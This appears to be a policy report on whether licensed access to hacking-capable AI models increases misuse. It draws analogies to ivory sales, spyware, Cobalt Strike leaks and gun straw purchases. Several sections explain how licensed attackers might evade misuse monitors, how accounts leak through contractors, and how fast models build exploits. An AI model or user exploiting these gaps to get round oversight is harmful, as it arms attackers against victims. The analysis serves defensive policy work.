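In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory. In July 2008 CITES approved China as a buyer, alongside Japan, in a one-off sale of government stockpiles. That autumn the two countries bought 107 tons from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to take business away from poachers.

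Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, explained why it might do the opposite. Let *Q* be the amount of legal ivory sold. *S* measures how strongly illegal supply rises with the illegal price, and *D* how strongly illegal demand falls with it. Each ton of legal ivory also creates *a* tons of new demand for illegal ivory, through reduced stigma or confusion about what is legal, and lets smugglers supply *b* more tons at any given price, through masking. Illegal production then changes by

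*Q* × (−*S* + *aS* + *bD*)/(*S* + *D*)

Suppose the sale is 100 tons and *S* equals *D*. With no stigma or masking effects, poachers produce 50 tons less. The reduction is smaller than the sale because the lower illegal price leads some buyers to buy more. If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, poachers produce 10 tons more. In this model, a bigger sale makes the change larger but never reverses its direction, so the 2008 sale could not have failed merely because it was too small.

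There is some direct evidence that the legal trade masked smuggling. China required a photo identity card for every legal carving larger than a trinket. The photographs were tiny and many carvings looked alike, so dealers sold a legal carving, kept its card and reused it for a smuggled piece. The evidence that the sale reduced stigma is weaker and consists mainly of opinions from a newspaper and a campaign group.

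### Counting dead elephants

Poachers leave carcasses behind, so researchers can measure illegal ivory production without relying on sellers. When CITES allowed an earlier ivory sale, to Japan in 1999, it had no poaching counts from before the sale to compare with what followed. It then set up a network of sites where field staff record dead elephants and judge whether poachers killed them.

Hsiang and Sekar used 562 annual records from 77 of these sites, covering 2003 to 2013. They studied the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed, because a count of poached elephants would also change with the elephant population and staff's search effort. Before the sale, the share averaged 34 per cent. It jumped by 13 percentage points in 2008 and averaged 50 per cent from then on.

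Hsiang and Sekar calculated that the jump meant about 66 per cent more poaching. An average site had 13 or 14 elephant deaths a year from other causes, so the change in the share implies a rise from about 7 poached elephants to between 11 and 12. Seizures of smuggled ivory in African countries also rose by about 71 per cent from 2009, although seizures depend partly on how hard the authorities look.

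The timing fits this explanation poorly. If poachers reacted to the July decision, poaching must have more than doubled in the second half of 2008 to raise the figure for the whole year by 66 per cent. The legal ivory did not reach China until early 2009, so dealers could not yet have used its identity cards to disguise smuggled pieces. A jump in 2008 would have to come from traders who expected the market to grow.

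### The dispute over the ivory data

CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) rejects Hsiang and Sekar's study. The group's own analysis showed poaching rising gradually from 2006 to 2011, with a brief dip in 2009 and no jump in 2008. The group argued that Hsiang and Sekar should have given more weight to records based on more carcasses. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one as poached can double the measured poaching rate.

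Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found the jump only at smaller sites. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of the poached elephants in the data, and poaching there continued its upward trend. When the team randomly reclassified carcasses at the smallest sites, changing seven from illegal to legal deaths made the jump statistically insignificant. Staff had found nearly 1,000 carcasses that year. A European grant to the monitoring programme may have led rangers to identify more deaths as poaching at about that time.

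In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) repeated the analysis with each site weighted by its average number of carcasses, and the jump was 12.8 percentage points instead of 12.9. They objected to weighting by each year's count because heavy poaching produces more carcasses, which would give the worst years extra influence.

Hsiang and Sekar also tested other explanations that the advisers had suggested. Shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to cause a jump in 2008. CITES had announced a moratorium on further sales in 2007, a year too early. Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds did not jump in 2008, and neither did poaching of rhinos, tigers and leopards in the limited data available. They did not claim that the sale was the only cause of the rise.

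This is a better reply to the advisers than to Do and colleagues. The jump remains under one reasonable form of weighting, but the two teams still disagree about the large sites. Do and colleagues split the sites by size and found no jump at the larger ones, whereas Hsiang and Sekar fitted a curve through all the sites and found a similar jump at nearly every size.

Price data also count against the masking explanation. Do and colleagues examined 4,873 raw ivory prices and found no marked change in 2008 in either Africa or China. As Hsiang and Sekar rightly note, a steady price can result from two opposite changes, since masking lowers the price and new demand raises it. But if smuggling had become cheaper, traders could have paid poachers more, and African prices should have risen relative to Chinese ones.

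Both sides agree that poaching was much worse by 2011 than in the mid-2000s, so the sale did not bring the lasting fall that its supporters had predicted. It may have contributed to the rise, but the evidence is too fragile to estimate by how much.

### Legal prostitution and reported trafficking

*Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?* (Cho, Dreher and Neumayer, 2013) describes two opposing effects of legalisation on trafficking. Legalisation removes the risk of prosecution, so more people buy and sell sex. If the share of sex workers who are trafficking victims stays the same, the number of victims grows with the market, which the paper calls the *scale effect*. The *substitution effect* lowers that share, because legal businesses have a reason to hire people who can lawfully work for them. If the market grows by half, the trafficked share has to fall by a third to keep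 the number of victims level.

To find out which effect is larger, they used a United Nations index that rates reported trafficking into each country from 0 to 5. After allowing for income, population, the rule of law and other differences, they found higher ratings where prostitution was legal. Countries where it was legal were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive the second-highest rating, for example. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they included low-income countries, which they considered largely irrelevant because few customers there could attract international traffickers.

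The index is a weak measure of trafficking. It summarises what 113 organisations reported between 1996 and 2003, and almost half of them were in Western Europe or North America. The UN agency had warned that its report did not give actual numbers of victims, as Weitzer points out in *Legalizing Prostitution*. Prostitution law should mainly affect sex trafficking, but the figures also include forced labour and other kinds of trafficking.

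Cho and colleagues argue that poor data would only make a real relationship harder to detect. That is true if the errors are unrelated to the law, but they may not be. Dutch officials, for example, regularly inspect legal sex businesses, so they may find victims police elsewhere would miss. A country where prostitution is legal could then report more trafficking because it is better at detecting it.

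The study also compares countries over a single period, so it cannot show whether trafficking rose after a country changed its law. Germany expanded legal prostitution in 2002, and both sides use it as an example. Cho and colleagues cite estimates that the minimum number of victims rose from 9,870 in 2001 to 12,350 in 2003. Weitzer cites police cases of sex trafficking, which fell from 1,016 in 2000 to 482 in 2014. The estimates cover only two years after the change, and police cases can fall because officers investigate less.

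Cho and colleagues accept that they have no conclusive proof, but others have been less careful. Weitzer (2025) complains in *Flawed research on the impact of law reform* that the finding has become conventional wisdom in news reports and legislative debates.

Weitzer expects legalisation to weaken organised crime, but the example of Nevada's casinos suggests that this can take decades. Organised crime moved in as soon as the state legalised casinos in 1931, and legal status alone did not drive it out. A state commission began to license and inspect the industry in 1959, and criminal involvement became negligible only in the mid-1970s.

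A market can also grow while harm falls. In 2003 a court decision unexpectedly decriminalised indoor prostitution in Rhode Island. Cunningham and Shah (2014), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, found that the indoor market grew. Using a synthetic control, they also estimated that reported rapes fell by 31 per cent and gonorrhoea among women by 39 per cent from 2004 to 2009. They did not study trafficking, so the result does not settle the argument with Cho and colleagues.

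### Nuclear technology for peaceful use

Civilian nuclear assistance is the closest parallel to a licensed AI capability. The supplier chooses its customers and requires them to use the technology peacefully, but some of the knowledge and equipment can also help make a weapon. India, for example, produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

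*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. Assistance can make a weapons program possible for a country that could not have attempted one before. However, a government that already wants a weapon may be more likely to ask for civilian help, which would produce the same pattern even if the help had no effect.

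Miller (2017) concluded in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argued that these programmes make a weapon technically easier to build, but also attract monitoring that can reveal a weapons programme and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), more than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened, and only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began an energy programme first.

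Five out of 15 does not measure the risk that an energy programme leads to a weapon. If countries had energy programmes in a fifth of all the years studied, and a third of weapons programmes began in those years, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme would be twice as high with an energy programme as without. CleanTechnica's critical article *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* puts the actual yearly chance at more than twice as high in countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction as in those without.

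That ratio does not show that the reactors caused the difference, because countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more technically advanced. There have also been so few weapons programmes that one or two cases could change the ratio a lot.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they studied different things. Fuhrmann counts research reactors and training as assistance, and a country can receive these without building a power station. Such a country gains knowledge but has no nuclear electricity supply that sanctions could threaten. Miller's explanation depends on customers continuing to need their suppliers. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is weakening US influence over customers, because the United States has less nuclear trade to offer or withhold.

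An AI developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more control than a reactor supplier, because it can end a customer's access immediately. The threat of losing access matters only if the customer would miss the service. As open-weight models improve, a licence holder who turns to crime has less to lose, because they can use one of those models instead.

### Exploits and commercial spyware

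Spyware is a test of whether legal revenue pays for tools that other people later use. An *exploit* is a way of using a flaw in software to break into a device. Governments buy exploits for espionage and policing, either from brokers or as part of spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2015, the broker Zerodium, which sold to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. In 2019, it offered up to $2 million.

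Payments of that size give skilled people a reason to look for flaws and keep them secret. The increase in payments does not prove that government demand grew, because Apple was also making its phones harder to attack. Google's researchers provide better evidence. In 2024 they attributed to commercial spyware companies 35 of 72 exploits that attackers had used since mid-2014 against previously unknown flaws in Google products. These companies depend on government customers, so lawful demand very probably increased the number of working exploits. The increase was smaller than 35, because some governments would have developed their own exploits if they could not buy them.

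Some of these exploits, or close copies, seem to have reached other attackers. In August 2024 Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian state had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites, using exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones used earlier by NSO Group and Intellexa, another spyware company. Apple and Google had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks threatened only people with outdated software. Google did not know how the hackers had obtained the exploits. They might have bought them from the same source, stolen them or reconstructed them from earlier attacks.

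The harm in this market includes misuse by the approved buyers, as well as harm from whatever leaked to others. Researchers have found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in several countries.

The spyware case is stronger evidence for the revenue explanation than the ivory case is for masking, but it does not show how much malicious hacking would have happened without government buyers. Criminals can often break in with stolen passwords or old flaws, which cost far less than a new iPhone exploit.

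### Which routes matter in AI

Growth in licensed AI probably comes mainly from new users, the people the developers want to reach. Both companies widened their programmes within months, so more defenders have access. This does not show how much defensive work they did with it, or how many of them had never used AI for hacking before.

With 0.5 per cent diversion, one attacker gains access for every 199 other licence holders. The growth is worthwhile if the 199 prevent more harm than the attacker adds. That seems likely for a tool that mainly helps people check whether a patch works. It is less certain for one that produces complete attacks, because a single attacker can use it against thousands of victims.

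A newcomer may also take a licence for honest testing, learn to develop exploits, and later use that skill to steal. Checks on applicants can do little about intentions that people form later, and withdrawing the licence does not remove the skill or the exploits the person has already saved. Fuhrmann's finding about the training of nuclear scientists is a reason to worry about this kind of market growth.

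Reduced stigma probably matters less. A hacking model's bad reputation is unlikely to deter professional criminals. A curious novice might be more willing to try one after seeing large companies sell similar tools, but there seems to be no direct evidence of this.

Masking works differently in AI because the developer sees every request, whereas a customs officer sees only the finished carving. Attackers can still hide malicious requests among legitimate ones. Licensed tiers may also help illicit resellers, since a seller's claim to be an authorised partner is more believable once real partners exist. And once an exploit leaves the licensed service, nothing in it shows whether its maker was entitled to make it.

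The revenue effect depends on which capability the money pays for. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to build its general model GPT-6 Astra, including its dangerous hacking ability, even if it sold no cyber licences. But the customers for specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber are the licensed users. If the extra ability in these models reaches attackers through diverted accounts, or through rivals who train their own models on the answers, licensed sales will have helped to pay for it.

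The evidence that malicious use has grown is much weaker than the evidence that defenders have gained wider access. Google reported growth in the underground trade in AI logins, but this is weak evidence about the tiers because most of those logins unlock ordinary accounts.

A developer's count of malicious users would have the same weakness as the trafficking index. The developer can see far more of what happens in a closely monitored tier than of what people do with open-weight models. If it finds more misuse after opening the tier, the reason may be better monitoring. The count would also miss attackers who never use the developer's service.

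Ivory offers a better method, despite the argument over its results, because field staff counted carcasses whether or not the sellers cooperated. The equivalent for AI would be a record of attacks, reported by victims and the firms that investigate for them, that starts before a tier opens. It would need to separate attacks that depended on a capability like the one in the tier from those that used older methods. CITES did not collect a baseline of carcass counts before the 1999 sale but had one by 2008. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their tiers without any comparable public record. They could still create a comparison by admitting similar groups of customers at different times, although an attacker in one group can strike victims anywhere.

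## How licensed goods reach people without a licence

In the worked example, licensing increased malicious use if more than one in 157 licences reached an attacker. Diversion takes four forms, and a measure that stops one may have no effect on another.

In *resale*, the holder sells access for money. The main limit on this is how much the holder has to lose. A penetration-testing firm that relies on Daybreak Red would risk its business for a little extra income, while someone who rarely uses their licence risks little. Identity checks help because they let the supplier refuse the same person a second licence.

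*Theft* does not benefit the licence holder, who may not notice it, so the threat of losing the licence only makes holders more careful. Technical protections, such as OpenAI's rules on security keys and approved network addresses, matter more.

*Sharing* happens when a partner, contractor or colleague lets someone else use their access, often for free and without meaning harm. Anthropic's user caps and device rules help limit it. Sharing is harder to prevent when outside firms run some of the systems people use to reach the model.

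*Misuse by the licence holder* occurs when an approved tester, or an employee of an approved firm, uses the tool for something the licence forbids. A security key can't prevent this because the person logging in is authorised, so the supplier has to rely on background checks and on monitoring what users do. Biological laboratories have the same problem with trusted insiders.

### Cobalt Strike

The closest precedent for a licensed hacking model is Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate an attacker who has already broken into a network. It dates from 2012 and now belongs to the security company Fortra. Fortra checks where each customer is and whether their intended use is plausible, and lets only approved applicants buy the program or download a trial.

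Criminals have obtained unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, a licensed tool for testing network security, despite controls on access. Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, traces these copies to the trial version, which spread to dark web marketplaces. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that hackers used unauthorised copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. In 2021, attackers with such a copy took over more than 80 per cent of the computer system of Ireland's public health service.

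Very few licensed copies have to leak for this to happen, because software costs nothing to copy and one leaked copy can supply every criminal who wants it. If a supplier had 5,000 customers and one customer's copy leaked, the diversion rate would be 0.02 per cent, far below the break-even rate in the worked example, but the tool would still be available to everyone.

On 31 March 2023, a US federal court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, to act against servers that criminals ran with unauthorised copies of security tools. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the order let them notify internet providers and emergency response teams, which help take the servers offline. Taking a server offline cuts the criminals' connection to the computers they have infected, but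 it doesn't delete their copies of the tools, and Microsoft expected them to try again.

As part of the crackdown on unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries in July 2024. By March 2025 the providers had taken down 593 of them. Fortra announced that month that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

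### Did unauthorised use really fall by 80 per cent?

Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks the infrastructure behind spam and malware, counts the servers from which criminals control infected machines. Its half-yearly reports, from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026), give figures for Cobalt Strike and for Sliver, a similar tool that anyone can download free of charge:

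| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

By the end of 2024, shortly before Fortra's announcement, the Spamhaus count was only about a third lower than in late 2023, and it was rising. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) reports a 12 per cent increase in six months, and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) shows that the count rose again in early 2025 before it fell.

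Both measures could still be right. Fortra's two-year period began in early 2023, so some of the fall may have come before this series starts. The two may also count different things. Suppose 100 rogue servers appear every week. If each runs for five weeks, about 500 are online at any moment. If that drops to one week, about 100 are online, a fall of 80 per cent. A count of every server seen over six months would be about 2,600 in both cases.

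Faster takedowns did play a part. Fortra reported that the average time between detecting an unauthorised server and taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra attributed this to automating much of the process with its partners, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The average does not include the time a server ran before anyone detected it.

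Other trackers still found Cobalt Strike in large numbers after the announcement. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike addresses in 2025, more than for any other tool or malware family it tracked. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* attributed about half of its detections of offensive security tools to Cobalt Strike, although the share was declining. None of these counts is exact, because a criminal's server can look much like an authorised tester's.

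In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus's count of Cobalt Strike servers fell to 80 per cent below its level in late 2023. Over the same period the number of Sliver servers nearly quadrupled, which offset almost half of the fall. The combined count for the two tools fell by 36 per cent. Spamhaus can't tell whether takedowns or a change in criminals' tactics caused the latest drop. A third possible cause is that security products had become good at detecting Cobalt Strike, which made it less useful to attackers.

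The takedowns probably reduced unauthorised use of Cobalt Strike, but they reduced attacks by less. Server counts don't show whether the same people switched tools, but an attacker who lost a Cobalt Strike server in 2026 could replace it with a free tool.

### When no copy leaves the supplier

Fortra can't switch off a leaked copy. Its *License Authorization Files* states that the program contacts the company only to fetch updates. The rival tool Brute Ratel shows how much a supplier's power to revoke licences depends on controlling the software. Brute Ratel's developer could revoke the licences of customers who turned out to be criminals, according to SANS, a security training organisation. In 2022 a version leaked that worked without a licence, so revocation couldn't stop anyone who had it. By late 2024 Brute Ratel had entered Spamhaus' list of the 20 most common malware families, with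 67 servers.

A leaked account for a hosted AI model, by contrast, serves a few people until the supplier closes it. The number of leaked accounts in use at any time is the number that leak each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one lasts. Suppose two accounts leak every week from a tier with 10,000 licences. Outsiders hold about four at a time if the supplier closes each one after two weeks, and about 52 if it takes six months.

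The worked example treats every diverted licence as one more malicious user, which exaggerates the harm if the supplier closes accounts quickly. But an attacker may need only a few hours to get a working exploit. Hosting also protects only until someone steals the model file, because the thief could then run the model without the supplier, much as with Cobalt Strike.

Nor does hosting prevent a licence holder from deliberately helping someone else. That is a familiar problem in the American gun trade.

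### Guns from licensed dealers

Licensed gun dealers in the United States have to run a background check on a customer before a sale. A *straw purchase* gets round the system because an eligible person buys the gun on behalf of someone else. The federal agency that licenses the dealers, known as ATF, asked its agents how guns had reached the illegal market in the trafficking cases they had investigated. For ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, the agents identified at least one channel in 8,373 cases from 2017 to 2021. The main ones connected with diversion were these:

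| Channel | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private person dealing without a licence | 40.7% |
| Straw purchase from a licensed dealer | 39.5% |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 17.3% |
| Theft from a private owner | 7.9% |
| Trafficking by a licensed dealer | 1.6% |

(Some cases involved more than one channel.)

Trafficking by dealers was rare, and straw purchases were about 25 times as common. In a similar ATF report from 2000, almost 9 per cent of investigations involved corrupt dealers. ATF suggests that better screening and regulation of dealers may explain the decrease, but the two reports used different methods. Better screening helps prevent straw purchases only if it results in dealers who turn away suspicious customers.

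These are shares of investigations, which may differ a lot from shares of guns because one case can involve a single pistol or hundreds. They also depend on which crimes ATF investigates. It handles thefts from dealers but has no direct jurisdiction over thefts from private owners, which are a matter for local police. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* records more than a million guns reported stolen in the same five years, over 95 per cent of them from private citizens. Theft from owners is probably a much larger source than its 7.9 per cent share of investigations suggests.

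ATF also traces guns recovered by police from the manufacturer to the last known retail buyer. It analysed requests to trace more than 1.9 million guns from 2017 to 2021 and identified the buyer in 77 per cent of them. Many of the guns were in someone else's possession when police recovered them. For pistols, the median time between retail sale and recovery was about three years. A trace normally ends at the first retail sale, so it can't show how often a gun changed hands afterwards or whether the buyer sold it, lent it or had it stolen. ATF warns that the traced guns are not a random sample of those used in crime.

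In surveys, prisoners who had a gun mostly say they got it from a street seller, a friend or a relative, and few say they bought it from a dealer. They may not tell the truth, and someone who buys a gun on the street rarely knows how it got there. But their answers fit the trafficking cases, in which the gun usually had a legal buyer or owner before it reached the illegal market.

Some states try to stop straw purchases by making buyers get a permit first. Connecticut introduced such a rule for handguns in 1995, and Missouri abolished its own in 2007. Having to apply to the authorities in person may deter someone from buying a gun for a friend. Comparing gun killings before and after each change is a weak test of this, because each comparison depends on a single state, killings rise and fall for many other reasons, and a permit can also reduce them by delaying or discouraging buyers who would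 have kept the gun. The number of guns police recover from someone other than the buyer soon after the sale would be a more direct measure of diversion.

The total scale is uncertain too. *The Supply Side of Violence*, by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimates that traffickers will have moved 1.27 million guns between 2017 and the end of 2026. Calculating a diversion rate would mean dividing that figure by the number of guns available to divert, including those sold decades ago. An AI developer can calculate its rate more easily because it knows how many licences are active.

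Straw purchases are also harder to make with AI licences than with guns. A straw buyer hands over a gun once, and it may work for decades. Someone who obtains an AI licence for another person has to keep the account open, pass any further checks and take the blame for whatever the other person does with it. But an organisation with a real business and identity can apply for a licence while intending to let someone else use it, and identity checks alone will not reveal that intention.

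### Prescribed opioids

The people who divert prescription painkillers are often patients or their families. Americans who misuse these drugs commonly say they got them from a friend or relative, or from their own prescription. Leftover tablets make this easy, so doctors can reduce diversion by prescribing fewer at a time. Limiting how much an AI customer can use works similarly, because a company that buys far more capacity than it needs can pass some on to others.

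In 2020 the Canadian province of British Columbia began to expand "safer supply", in which doctors prescribe opioids to people who would otherwise depend on contaminated street drugs. Many patients took tablets home. Critics warned that some were selling or trading them, and in 2025 the province moved towards having health workers watch patients take their doses. Supervision limits resale, as in the Swiss heroin clinics, but it requires frequent visits, which may drive away some of the patients the programme was meant to help.

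Researchers disagree about the programme's overall effect, and part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. Patient records can show whether those who received the drugs were less likely to die, but they leave out anyone who took a diverted tablet. Province-wide figures include both groups, but they also reflect every other change in the drug supply. Licensed AI has the same problem. A developer that studies its approved customers may find that nearly all of them use the model well, while the harm comes from people who were never its customers.

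### Claude Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. According to a secondhand account in The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group got in through a contractor's environment, apparently with help from a contractor's employee. This makes it mainly a case of sharing, as this report uses the term.

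The access was illicit, but there is no sign of malicious use. The group described itself as curious, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that it had been building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or anything outside the contractor's environment. Most of what is known about the group's activities comes from its own members, who had good reason to play down anything worse.

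The incident also shows the limits of revoking access. Anthropic could have cut off the group at any time, but according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported on it. An attacker with the same access would also have had two weeks to use the model.

One incident is not enough to estimate a rate of diversion, but it shows how much the rate depends on what is counted. About 50 organisations had access, so one leak gives a rate of about 2 per cent. If those organisations gave access to 5,000 people and five outsiders got in, the rate per person would be 0.1 per cent. The worked example counts only licences that reach malicious users, so its rate would be zero if none of the five meant harm. Each of these figures would also be a minimum, because a more careful group would not have given a journalist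 a demonstration and might have gone undetected.

### Licensees, intermediaries and account protections

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos and that a leak became more likely with every organisation Anthropic added. For example, if each person with access had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 people and 95 per cent with 3,000.

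In that example, the rate of diversion stays at one leak per 1,000 people, however many join. The number of licensees therefore matters most when a single leak could do enormous damage. When each leak does limited damage, the benefits may grow with the number of honest users, as the leaks do. The rate would rise if later applicants had weaker security than the first ones, or if the developer checked them less thoroughly to keep up with demand, which is a reason to be more careful about later licences than early ones.

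Developers should also count individual users rather than licences, because one of Anthropic's Red Team licences can cover 75 people, any of whom could lend their account, lose control of it or misuse it.

Intermediaries can raise or lower the rate. A contractor with direct access to the model adds staff and computer systems that the developer doesn't control, as happened with Mythos. A security firm that builds the model into a scanning product gives its customers accounts that are much less useful to a thief than direct access would be. The number of firms with direct access is therefore probably a better guide to the risk than the number of customers they serve. In the gun trade, careful vetting may have made corrupt dealers rare, but straw purchasers still buy from dealers and thieves still break into their shops.

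Account protections should reduce theft more than other kinds of misuse. Criminals already sell stolen AI logins in bulk, and a login that works only with a physical key or from an approved device is worth far less to them. These protections also make casual lending inconvenient, but they do little to stop misuse by a contractor who is authorised to log in, or by an approved tester who decides to rob a client.

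They also burden honest users less than stricter eligibility rules do, since a security key is a small nuisance but doesn't turn anyone away. Developers could extend the idea to partners by giving contractors access that expires automatically when a project ends, so that a forgotten account doesn't stay open for an outsider to find.

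## Whether licensing makes misuse easier to detect

Licensing might help a developer find attackers even if it deters none of them. Once most honest security professionals have moved to a verified tier, a suspicious request from outside that tier is more likely to come from an attacker.

Suppose that in one month a developer's screening system flags hacking requests from 20,000 legitimate users and 200 malicious ones, so about 1.0 per cent of the flagged users are malicious. If 90 per cent of the legitimate users then move to a verified tier, 2,000 legitimate users and 200 attackers remain, and the malicious share rises to 9.1 per cent. A team that investigated 1,000 of the flagged accounts at random would expect to find about 10 attackers before the move and 91 after it.

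Most of the gain comes from the last legitimate users to move:

| Legitimate users who move | Legitimate users who remain | Malicious share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 9.1% |
| 99% | 200 | 50% |

A tier that attracts only half of the honest users therefore does little to help detect misuse. The share that joins may be higher among honest users who make the most dangerous requests. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that expert-level techniques interest fairly few people, most of whom work for known organisations and can pass verification. Basic techniques interest many more people, including students and hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them. Independent testers who work at the expert level may have trouble passing verification for the same reason.

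Even if 9.1 per cent of flagged users were attackers, a developer that banned everyone it flagged would ban ten honest users for every attacker. A milder response makes more sense. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company makes the model refuse most dual-use hacking requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and may prompt their owners to apply for trusted access. When honest users apply, the developer has fewer accounts left to investigate. But ignoring the prompt is weak evidence of guilt, since some honest people also avoid identity checks.

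### Attackers inside the verified tier

Some attackers will get into the verified tier, by deception or with a stolen account. If 50 of the 200 get in, they make up 0.28 per cent of its 18,050 users, and a random check of 1,000 accounts would find about three of them. Outside the tier, attackers' share of users falls from 9.1 to 7.0 per cent.

Those 50 attackers also face fewer safeguards than before. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows how an attacker could use a flaw), compared with 5 per cent under ordinary access. If each licensed attacker does five times as much harm as an unlicensed one, the 50 licensed attackers do more harm in total than the 150 unlicensed ones.

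Licensed users who misuse their access also make requests that look normal. OpenAI blocks users outside its trusted programme from searching for flaws on a large scale or developing chained exploits. Such requests are a clear warning sign in an ordinary account, but they are part of a penetration tester's job.

Monitoring therefore has to be much more accurate inside the tier than outside it. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users would flag 135 attackers and 20 honest users outside the tier, so 87 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Inside the tier, it would flag 45 attackers and 180 honest users, so only 20 per cent would be correct. For half of the alarms inside the tier to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 0.25 per cent of honest users.

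Monitoring also has to be fast. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, GPT-6 Astra developed a working exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to develop one for a browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. A weekly review could catch an attacker only after they had obtained the exploit. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA, so most of the monitoring has to be automatic.

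A tester's permission to attack a particular system is the hardest thing to establish, because the request may contain no evidence either way. The safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation and protections against stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In one of OpenAI's tests, the model avoided exploiting an out-of-scope service 99.93 per cent of the time, even without safety instructions. This is good evidence that the model keeps to stated limits, but a dishonest tester can claim permission they don't have.

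A developer knows more about licensed users than about ordinary ones. It can compare their activity with the work they described when they applied, and look for sudden changes that suggest a stolen account. Irregular suggests granting provisional access and reviewing how people use it over time. This would help more against attackers who reveal themselves early than against those who first do months of honest work.

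### Customers who want no data kept

A developer needs a record of past requests to catch an attacker who spreads an operation over many of them, but many business customers don't want their requests recorded. Under *zero data retention*, the developer keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Security firms have good reason to want this, because a log of a penetration test can amount to a list of the client's unfixed flaws. But without a record, automated checks can judge each request only on its own.

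OpenAI warned in April that it might limit customers' use of its more permissive cyber models without data retention, especially through third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention. By late November, Anthropic was offering a test version of a system that lets companies keep their own data, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

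In September, OpenAI began to roll out a misuse-monitoring system called Private Safety Processing, which it listed among the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it works. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests. When they find a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act. Its staff can't read the content, even when it has been flagged. The customer receives the full alert and may share the content with OpenAI to appeal or to help an investigation.

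OpenAI's data rules allow it to declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after giving written notice. It then stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes the logs from human review unless the law requires it.

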